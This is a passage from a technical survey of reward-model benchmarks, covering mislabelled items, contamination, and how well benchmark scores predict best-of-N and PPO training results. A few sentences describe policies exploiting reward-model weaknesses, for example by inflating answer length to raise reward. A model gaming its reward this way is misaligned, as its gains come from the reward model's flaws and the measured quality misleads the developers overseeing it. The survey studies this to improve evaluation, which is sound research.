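The strength of the evidence also varies. In RM-Bench's chat items, 151 of the 199 flagged pairs have a Δℓ above 0.05, the cutoff for manual review, compared with 8 of the 23 flagged pairs in precise instruction following.

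### Three sources of wrong labels

**Construction rules** cause the most errors. A benchmark's rule can mark a response as better for reasons that have little to do with quality. One RM-Bench prompt is a request for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response marked as better was shortened to a single sentence that restates the task and contains no code, while the rejected response is a working program. The rule depends on a correct answer staying correct when it is shortened, but here the shortening removed the answer.

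Other rules produce different errors. In a RewardBench item about business etiquette in Japan, the official answer claims that women are expected to lead meetings. It became the official answer because GPT-4 rated the longer response higher. In a coding item, the task is to average a range of integers and round to the nearest whole number. The official program always rounds down, so for 2 and 5 it gives 3 instead of 4, but the tests used to verify it don't catch the bug. A safety item penalises a model for preferring a useful draft of a legal notice about a shared fence over a refusal to write one.

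**Inherited errors** pass from an older dataset into a newer one. A GSM8K question says that Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the official answer is 150, as if Nancy ate only one a day. The multiple-choice version doesn't include 240 as an option.

One label error in JudgeBench came from the exam MMLU-Pro. A calculus problem about a hawk dropping its prey has the answer 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro made it a ten-option question and marked 198.7 as correct. JudgeBench then paired a response that chose 198.7 with one that chose 202.7 and labelled the first as better. Both responses are wrong, so the item doesn't measure whether a judge can recognise the right answer.

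**Items without a single best answer** are the third source. In one RewardBench pair, the judge must choose between two slogans for an environmental charity. In a MATH-MC item, two of the four options differ only by a space in the formula's code. All 16 MATH-MC items that Land and Bikel reviewed by hand had duplicate options of this sort. A reward model could learn from such pairs in a large training set, where noise tends to average out, but a benchmark counts each one as a success or a failure.

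### What wrong labels do to claims that a subset is hard

A low score can mean that an item is difficult or that its official answer is wrong. These are especially hard to tell apart in RM-Bench's hard setting, which compares a shorter or plainer correct answer with a richer incorrect one. A reward model may prefer the richer answer because the model is biased toward detail or because the short answer leaves out what the user asked for.

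The audit allows a rough estimate of how much wrong labels lower scores in hard chat. In the whole pool, 81% of flagged items are faulty. If the same share holds in hard chat, a perfect judge that always rejected the wrong labels would score about 74% there. The best reward model in the original RM-Bench paper scored 34%. Wrong labels therefore explain part of the low scores, but most of the gap remains, and style bias is the most likely reason.

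Wrong labels matter more for the highest scores. By the same calculation over all four domains, a perfect judge would score about 90% on the hard setting. Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported 93.5% for their best reward model, the experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 40 million pairs. The 90% estimate is rough because the share of flagged items that are really faulty varies by subset, but a model probably has to agree with some wrong labels to score 93.5%.

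Training a model to raise its hard score could also teach it to accept inadequate answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used these items as a training target and raised accuracy on hard chat from 30% to 66%. Some of that gain may have come from accepting more answers that are too short to be useful.

The evidence on precise instruction following is less certain. A perfect judge would score 79% on the audited part of the domain if all 23 flagged items are wrong, and 93% if only the eight above the stricter cutoff are wrong. Either way, most leading models scored below 55% in 2025, which shows a real weakness. But bad items may account for most of the gap between 100% and the 82% reported for one judge in 2026.

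In one of those eight, for example, the prompt asks for at least ten different palindromes of five letters or more. The official answer has seven valid ones and a rejected response has eight. Neither follows the instruction, but the benchmark requires a winner.

### Reward models on preference items and on factual questions

The mixed pool puts every model on one ability scale, so it can show whether a model does better or worse on a subset than its overall ability predicts. Land and Bikel kept the item parameters fixed, re-estimated each model's ability on each subset, and subtracted the model's average across subsets from each estimate.

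Reward models performed above their own average on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench's safety items, and below it on the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. The deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability among the 114 models.

Based on overall ability alone, an average reward model has a 63% chance of success on a four-way item with discrimination 2, difficulty 0 and ceiling 1. A deviation of +0.3 raises that chance to 73%, and a deviation of −0.3 lowers it to 52%. A developer who knew only the model's overall ability would underestimate its performance on preference items and overestimate it on factual ones.

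A benchmark with one item format can't reveal this pattern. A model that scores 75% on RewardBench 2 might be good at everything or mainly good at comparing chat answers, and only testing it on other kinds of question can show which.

The pattern doesn't prove that item format is the cause, because the formats also differ in content. The multiple-choice items are nearly all mathematics, while the preference items include chat and safety. Comparing MATH-MC with RM-Bench's mathematics pairs would help separate the effects of format and content, since both use problems from the MATH collection.

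The multiple-choice format may also lower reward models' scores, because they learn from full responses but here have to score bare options such as "20". Still, Fein and colleagues chose GSM8K-MC for their bias tests partly because current reward models do reasonably well on it but have room to improve.

### One reward model agrees with the wrong labels

A good judge should usually disagree with a wrong label. On preference items, most of the six reward models, much like the language models, matched the flagged labels about 38% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading model on RewardBench 2 in 2025, matched them 78% of the time. On factual multiple-choice questions, reward models did not match wrong labels unusually often.

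Agreeing with a wrong label raises a model's benchmark score. About 10% of the audited RewardBench 2 items were flagged, so matching their labels 78% of the time instead of 38% would add about 4 points, if those rates hold on that benchmark. The Skywork model led the next model on the 2025 leaderboard by only 2 points. But RM-Bench contributes about 70% of the flagged preference items, so the 78% rate may reflect RM-Bench more than RewardBench 2.

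Land and Bikel offer two explanations. One is contamination, where benchmark items or close copies got into the training data and the model learned the wrong labels along with the right ones. The other is over-optimisation, where developers see their scores on public benchmarks and keep the data and models that raise them. A model can then learn patterns specific to a benchmark even if it never trains on the items.

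Contamination has happened before in this model series. Nathan Lambert's note *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* describes an unintentional overlap between RewardBench and the first Skywork preference dataset, which included pairs from the Magpie collection. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork removed 4,957 overlapping pairs from the next version of the dataset.

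For the V2 models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched prompts and responses for shared runs as short as five words, had a language model sort the matches, and found no real contamination. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, objects that such searches can miss a paraphrased question or one with its options in a different order. Outsiders can't check because Skywork hasn't released the V2 training data.

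Wang, who has built competing reward models and datasets, devised an indirect test of whether a reward model has adapted to JudgeBench's template. The benchmark's knowledge questions tell the responding model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Deleting that instruction and the repeated letters doesn't change which response is correct, so a large fall in accuracy would suggest that the reward model had adapted.

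| Skywork reward model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The 13.6-point drop, or 21 of 154 questions, suggests over-fitting in the experimental 40-million-pair version. The standard V2 model, whose name appears on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, dropped no more than the others, so this test doesn't explain its agreement with wrong labels.

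The base model also matters. On RM-Bench's hard items, the standard V2 model built on Llama scored 86.5%, while the one built on Qwen3 8B scored 70.1% after training on the same 26 million pairs. If overlap in those pairs alone explained the result, the Qwen version should have gained about as much, unless the two base models memorise differently. Wang suggests that Llama may have been trained on some of the material before Skywork's training began.

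Another possible explanation is that a reward model penalises any error heavily and ignores missing detail. Many flagged RM-Bench pairs pair a short answer with a more detailed one that contains a small error, so such a model would agree with those labels without having seen them before.

The audit's data can't separate these explanations because they all lead to a match with the official answer. New items built by the same rules would help. On the mislabelled ones, a model that had memorised the old labels would lose its unusual agreement with the official answer, while one that had learned the benchmark's rule would keep it.

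### How far to trust the flags

GPT-5.4 supplied most of the verdicts on whether a label was wrong, but it is also a strong model, and items are flagged when strong models disagree with their labels. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and refitted everything, and the ranking of items hardly changed. That rules out direct circularity, but strong models could still share a mistake. GPT-5.4 also made errors, including wrongly accepting the official answer to the palindrome item, apparently because it relied on other models' wrong counts.

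The statistical model treats the 114 sets of answers as independent once ability is taken into account, but models from one family, or with similar training data, often fail on the same items. Land and Bikel left out models whose pass/fail records correlated at 0.8 or more, but the highest remaining correlation was 0.78, so the number of independent sets of answers is well below 114.

The item curves also simplify by using a single ability scale for chat, code and safety. The results for reward models show that a model's ability isn't quite the same in all three, so a specialist's correct answers in its own field can look like lucky guesses by a weak model.

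The test has the most trouble with items on which strong models share a mistake. Weak models may guess at random while stronger ones all choose the same plausible wrong option, so accuracy falls as models get stronger, just as it does when an item is mislabeled. GPQA's wrong options are meant to tempt people who aren't experts, and the test flagged 6 of its 165 items. If the official answers are right, as Land and Bikel assume, all six are false alarms. That 4% rate is close to the 5% for the whole pool, so most flags on a difficult and carefully checked exam could be false. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to change its label.

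### Repairing the benchmarks

Land and Bikel have published the suspect items and every model's answers, so others can recalculate scores without those items. To correct the benchmarks, someone still has to decide which suspect items to drop, relabel or keep. Researchers also still use scores from before the audit, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet did in September 2026 when they compared their reward model with earlier RM-Bench results.

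Anyone with item-by-item results from enough models with a wide range of ability can repeat the analysis. The table shows how the share of mislabels among the top 100 items fell when Land and Bikel used fewer models.

| Models | Mislabels in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

The Stanford AIMS Lab has released item-level results from 188 systems on Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2, which should be enough for an audit. Its JudgeBench results cover only 19 systems, so an audit based on them alone would produce more false alarms.

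*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a related approach, flagging questions with unusual response patterns for expert review. It also assumes that one overall score sums up a model's ability, so it may have similar trouble with specialist models.

Benchmark makers could run such a check before release and review any item whose official answer most strong models reject. This would have easily caught RM-Bench's one-sentence "programs". Later audits with newer models can find more errors, because those models may reject a wrong answer that every model in the first panel accepted.

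## Whether test scores predict results in use: best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

Even a benchmark with no wrong labels could be a poor guide to which reward model a developer should use. Trying every candidate in a full training run costs too much, so developers rely on benchmark scores. To test whether those scores predict performance in practice, several teams have scored reward models on a benchmark, used each model for best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and compared the results.

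### Preference Proxy Evaluations: built to predict training outcomes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 language models, voted on by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five exams in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from one language model, and the exam's checker marked each response right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses, because these leave a reward model little to choose between.

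They calculated 12 measures, seven from the votes and five from the graded responses.

| Data | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Accuracy | how often the reward model agrees with the voter, leaving out ties |
| Votes | Spearman and Kendall correlations | whether it ranks the 20 language models in the same order as the voters |
| Votes | Row-wise Pearson correlation | whether it gives each language model similar win rates against the others |
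| Votes | Separability, confidence agreement, Brier score | whether its confidence in the differences between language models is justified |
| Graded responses | Accuracy | how often a right response scores above a wrong one, in five sampled pairs per prompt |
| Graded responses | AUC | how well the scores separate right from wrong responses, after rescaling within each prompt |
| Graded responses | Maximum score | the best result of best-of-N sampling at any N from 1 to 32 |
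| Graded responses | End score | the result at N = 32 |
| Graded responses | Error | how far the selected responses fall short of the best available, averaged over N |

Comparing a reward model's maximum score with its end score can reveal a flaw that pairwise tests miss. If the model picks a right answer more often from eight candidates than from 32, the larger set probably contains wrong answers with some feature that the model overrates.

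For the training experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all the answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen response, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The table lists the results with each reward model's average accuracy on the graded responses.

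| Reward model | Arena score of the trained Llama | Accuracy on graded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% |
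| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, left Llama no better than it was before training.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which compare whole rankings of language models, had almost no predictive value. A reward model can rank 20 language models correctly while misjudging many individual pairs, because the errors average out, but each misjudged pair becomes a bad example in training. Among the exams, mathematics was the most useful predictor. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did, raising the correlation to up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit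 a reward model's weakness in any one area.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. But Frick and colleagues had picked the nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and differences among models that all score well on a test may be mostly noise.

The 0.77 correlation is also likely to be too high, because it is among the best of more than 70 combinations of measure and category, each tested on only nine models. With so few models, a single one can change a correlation a lot. In the table above, accuracy on graded responses correlates at about 0.60 with the Arena score, but at about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Finally, most of the training prompts came from the same pool of Chatbot Arena conversations as the test pairs, and visitors to the same site judged the results, so PPE's human votes may predict less well for an assistant with different users.

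### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N selection

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, RewardBench 2, with many more reward models. In the selection experiment, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tasks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it selected.

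The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), coding (HumanEval+), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), chat (AlpacaEval 2), precise instructions (IFEval) and factual questions (PopQA). The Factuality domain best predicted the overall result, probably because factual errors can spoil an answer to almost any question. The Math domain predicted results on both mathematics tasks and coding especially well. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but they also correlated less strongly with results on the other five tasks.

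Focus and Ties predicted less, and Malik and colleagues say that none of the seven tasks directly measures the skills that Focus and Ties test. The wrong answers in Focus respond to a different question, which a language model is unlikely to do often when it answers the real prompt 16 times. The margin check in Ties makes no difference in best-of-N sampling, because selecting any right answer is enough.

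The correlation also depends on the language model. Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, but these got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a fairly weak language model that makes many mistakes.

### RewardBench 2 and training with PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for RLHF. It makes an answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. As the policy changes, it produces new kinds of answers, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in the benchmark.

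Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The model scored 54.1 before this training, and 60.3 when trained instead with DPO on the Tulu preference data that many of the reward models had learned from. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. Scores can be compared only within a column, because the best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks.

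| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

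Nine of the reward models shared the policy's lineage and were trained with normal preference data on the Tulu prompts that PPO also used. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to about 68.5, but the policies they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Beyond a moderate level, higher benchmark scores did not lead to better policies. Very low scores, however, corresponded to worse policies. Three reward models that Malik and colleagues had deliberately spoiled by reversing preferences scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

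The positive correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results depends entirely on those three models. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.72. Without those three, it is about −0.72, because the reward models built on Llama Instruct scored highest on the benchmark but produced the worst policies. For best-of-16 selection, the correlation among the same 14 models is still positive, at about 0.66.

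### When the reward model comes from another lineage

A lineage is a series of models in which each is trained from the one before. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model, but Malik and colleagues treat them as separate lineages because their later training differed. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct scored 69.4 to 72.9 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4, close to the 54.1 measured before that training. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

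The mismatched reward models judged the starting policy's answers reasonably well. That policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, also wrote the candidates for best-of-16 selection, where the reward model with a score of 72.9 made the best choices of all 17. The trouble in training must come from something that doesn't affect selection, such as the size of the gaps between scores or the new answers that appear as the policy changes.

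The same three reward models also had the highest scores of the 17 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE's graded responses, so a developer who switched to one of those benchmarks would still have had no warning. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a leading reward model's training recipe to one's own base model rather than downloading that model.

Three reward models are too few to establish a general rule about lineage. The experiment also covered only models that used the policy's tokenizer, which excluded less closely related models such as Qwen. In PPE's DPO experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward improved a Llama model although the two come from different developers. A mismatch in training prompts also lowered policy scores somewhat. Two reward models matched the policy's lineage but had trained only on Skywork data, and their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5.

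### Why the right order can still teach slowly

A reward model can put every answer in the right order and still be a slow teacher if it gives the policy's usual answers nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the policy is likely to write:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

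Suppose a policy gives good, fair and poor answers a third of the time each, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these four kinds of answer as follows.

| Reward model | Good | Fair | Poor | Gibberish | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 100% | 0.327 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −1.00 | 100% | 0.0003 |

Both models would get full marks on a benchmark, and both use the full range from −1 to 1. But B uses nearly all of its range on gibberish that the policy doesn't write. At the start of this kind of training, the push towards an answer is proportional to the answer's probability times its lead over the average score. For the good answer, that is 1/3 × 0.70 = 0.23 with A and 1/3 × 0.02 = 0.007 with B, so the policy initially improves 35 times faster with A. In best-of-N sampling, the two models would always choose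 the same answer.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one very good answer a far higher score than any other.

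Reward variance also depends on the policy. If another policy often wrote gibberish, B would separate its answers well, and training with B could improve it quickly. This may explain the lineage results, but testing that would require measuring the variance of the rewards that Malik and colleagues' models give to Tulu's answers.

To check the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia 2.8B, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true measure of quality. They built five reward models, varying the share of training pairs written by the policy itself. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, adjusted to a common scale.

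| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy's true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models also beat ArmoRM itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. After one pass, improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These coefficients come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow.

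High variance doesn't make up for wrong judgements. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. The policies trained on it gained the most in its own score, but not the most in true quality. Accurate reward models also improved quality with less drift from the starting policy. In long runs, policies trained on inaccurate ones stopped improving sooner or got worse. The best of the four public models differed from policy to policy.

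### The case that accuracy is a weak guide

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had raised doubts about accuracy before these experiments, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then tested all 90 ordered pairs, in which the first model stood in for true human preference and the second was used to select answers or train a policy. For each pair, they measured how often the two models agreed on RewardBench items and how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved.

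Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the result for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this a weak relationship, mainly because reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. They also worked out what would happen if a reward model's score were the true quality plus random noise. The share of a gain in score that reflects a real improvement would then be

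variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

An accuracy of 75% would mean that half of any gain is real, and 90% would mean that about nine-tenths is. In the experiments, accuracy did not determine the outcome so directly. With one model as the true preference, selecting from more candidates hardly ever lowered true quality, but with another, quality eventually fell for nearly every reward model, even at similar accuracy. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones because selection and training favor the responses that those errors overrate.

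Later results resolve the critique for best-of-N sampling but strengthen it for PPO. RewardBench 2 scores reached a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N performance across a far more varied group of reward models. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment with 17 reward models, benchmark scores failed to predict results by a much wider margin than in the 2024 paper, whose ten reward models all shared the policy's lineage.

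Wen and colleagues also looked for ways to make accuracy a better predictor of results. For best-of-N sampling, the best test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, the best pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards answers that are all fairly good. Testing on the same subject as the task helped with best-of-N sampling. Accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with results in mathematics, while no other category reached 0.35. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics fell to 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the answers to others.

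Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N selection and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, both within the margin of error. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. With the cost of human labelling fixed, the advantage shrank quickly for selection and mostly disappeared for PPO.

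### CheemsBench and the source of the labels

Some of the same researchers then built CheemsBench, a Chinese benchmark with five responses to each of 2,492 prompts (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025, *CHEEMS*). Annotators compared the responses three at a time. When their choices formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, an algorithm treated those responses as tied. The benchmark reports accuracy on pairs and an exact-match rate, the share of prompts for which the reward model gets every pair right. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best existing model, got about 75% of pairs right but got every pair right on only 31 to 33% of prompts.

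In a test of whether benchmark scores predict results in use, 26 reward models each chose from 32 answers on three tasks, two in Chinese and one in English. CheemsBench scores correlated more strongly with the results than RewardBench or RMB scores did, even on the English task. Replacing the human labels with GPT-4o's, while keeping the same prompts and responses, made CheemsBench a worse predictor. This suggests that the source of the labels matters as well as the number of responses. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning.

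### Newer tests, including reinforcement learning

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can predict which response suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 pairs has one response that meets the user's criteria and one written to avoid them, and human raters rated both high in general quality. The best model scored 75.9% in its best subject area. But in the main test the reward models are given neither the user's history nor the criteria, so they can succeed only where the user's wishes match common taste. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 to 99% when given the criteria.

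The study then used six reward models to select answers from a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and to train it. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 with six models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, InternLM2-1.8B, came second in both uses, while PPO with InternLM2-20B made the policy worse.

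Ma and colleagues nevertheless call their benchmark a faithful predictor, partly because it scored 0.92 and 0.93 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. The benchmark did identify the best of the six reward models, InternLM2-7B. But a ranking that put the best model first and the other five in reverse order would still get an NDCG of 0.90. The paper also gives narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these don't show whether the pattern would hold for other reward models.

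Two other recent studies also found that accuracy poorly predicts training results. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with generative reward models whose accuracy on HelpSteer3 all fell between 73% and 76%. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the policies' results, which is unsurprising over such a narrow range. A stricter score that also checks the reward model's stated reasons had a correlation of 0.95. A reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason may misjudge new answers that the policy writes, so checking reasons could help.

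*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on the chat test ArenaHard. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter model kept its answer length much more stable and scored about 3% higher on a mathematics exam. The choice of reward model changed coding results by less than 1%.

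### How many reward models each correlation rests on

The uncertainty in these correlations depends mainly on the number of reward models, not the number of prompts in the benchmark. The table gives rough 95% ranges from a standard formula. It also includes *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations whose published figures are consistent with a sample of nine reward models.

| Benchmark | Use | Reward models | Correlation | Rough 95% range |
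|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2 | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| PPE, accuracy on votes | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench items, relabelled by Wen and colleagues | best-of-N | 10, in 90 pairs | 0.75 | unclear, because the pairs overlap |
| RewardBench items, relabelled by Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10, in 90 pairs | 0.64 | unclear, because the pairs overlap |
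| PRMB | best-of-N | 9 | 0.70 (ranks) | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Personalized RewardBench | best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 (ranks) | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 (ranks) | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Only the first result is precise. *PRMB* presents its rank correlation of 0.70 as an improvement on RewardBench 2, which had a correlation of 0.63 with the same results. But there were only nine models, so swapping two of them in the ranking could account for the whole difference.

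Even the ranges in the table are too narrow, because the formula treats the reward models as a random sample. Researchers choose the models and often build several from the same base model and data. The range for RewardBench 2 with PPO lies entirely above zero, yet removing the three deliberately spoiled reward models turns the correlation negative.

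## What the cases share, and how to read a score from a mixed set of items

All seven cases test how well a reward model agrees with official answers that were fixed before it scored anything. They differ in item format, the source of those answers, and the behaviour they target.

| Case | Item format | Source of labels | Behaviour targeted | Can expose | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | pairs | ratings, unit tests, construction rules, manual checks | general quality, refusals, reasoning | a wrong rule, such as always preferring refusals | differences among the best models |
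| RM-Bench | pairs, with each answer in three styles | answer keys, unit tests, planted errors | correctness when style conflicts with it | how far length and Markdown outweigh correctness | other kinds of style; the size of a preference |
| RewardBench 2 | sets of four, plus ties | programs, votes, language models, construction rules, manual checks | skill in six domains | weak domains; arbitrary favourites among right answers | bias against hedging; a poor match with the policy in training |
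| RMGAP | the same responses as pairs and as sets of four | construction rule | fitting the answer to the user's situation | a fixed taste in style; rankings that change with the wording | factual errors; unsafe answers |
| One-feature tests | answers or prompts that differ in one feature | answer keys | length, hedging, option order, agreement | the size of a particular bias | biases that nobody thought to test |
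| Conditional Accuracy Profiles | pairs, in both orders | answer keys, planted errors | four kinds of error, three changes in presentation, stated reasons | separate weaknesses, such as missed omissions | errors that models make naturally |
| Audit of seven benchmarks | pairs, sets of four, multiple choice | all of the kinds above | agreement with official answers | wrong labels; uneven skill across kinds of test | mistakes that strong models share |

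Format, topic and label source tend to change together. In the audit, the multiple-choice items are nearly all mathematics, with labels from answer keys. The sets of four are mostly chat and safety prompts, with labels from language models, programs and construction rules. This makes it hard to compare scores from different rows of the table, or from different parts of one mixed-format test.

### Correcting for guessing

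Guessing scores 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four. On the audit's pool, where 63% of the items are pairs and the rest have four options, it would score about 41%. The usual correction for an item with k options is

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Subtracting the chance rate from the accuracy and dividing by one minus the chance rate gives a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. An accuracy of 70% on pairs becomes (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40, and 49% on sets of four becomes (0.49 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.32.

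Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got those two accuracies in *RMGAP*, and both came from the same scores for the same responses. If the correction put the two formats on one scale, the two accuracies would match.

The corrected scores for pairs and sets of four differ because the formula assumes that a model can identify the correct answer on some items and guesses blindly on the rest. A model that could identify 40% of the answers would pass 70% of pairs and 55% of sets of four, and both would correct to 0.40. Real reward models have partial knowledge, so each extra competing response gives them another chance to get the item wrong. The correction removes the credit for blind guessing but doesn't adjust for this added difficulty.

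Wrong answers also differ in how tempting they are. Land and Bikel fit the floor of each item curve to the models' answers. Fixing every floor at the guessing rate instead hurt their detection of wrong labels more than any other change they tried to the limits on the curves.

Counting ties as failures can also push a corrected score below zero, the level expected from guessing. On RMGAP, which counts them this way, Qwen2.5-7B's ratings passed 43.8% of pairs and 20.0% of sets of four, or −0.12 and −0.07 after correcting for guessing. A tester should decide how to score ties before making this correction.

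Averaging corrected scores also changes how much each format counts. One extra percentage point adds 0.020 to the corrected score on pairs and 0.013 on sets of four, so pairs get 1.5 times the weight, relative to sets of four, that they would have in an average of raw percentages. The correction also doubles the margin of error for pairs and increases it by about a third for sets of four.

### Weighting the parts

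An overall score depends on how much weight each part gets. In the 2025 RewardBench 2 results from Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats QRM-Gemma-2-27B by 79.5 to 76.7 because the official score weights all six domains equally. If every prompt counted equally instead, QRM would win by 83.0 to 80.4. The table shows why the ranking changes.

| Domain | Prompts | Weight, domains equal | Weight, prompts equal | Gemini's lead, in points |
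|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 16.7% | 26.5% | −14.9 |
| Factuality | 475 | 16.7% | 25.5% | −3.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 16.7% | 24.1% | −7.7 |
| Math | 183 | 16.7% | 9.8% | +19.8 |
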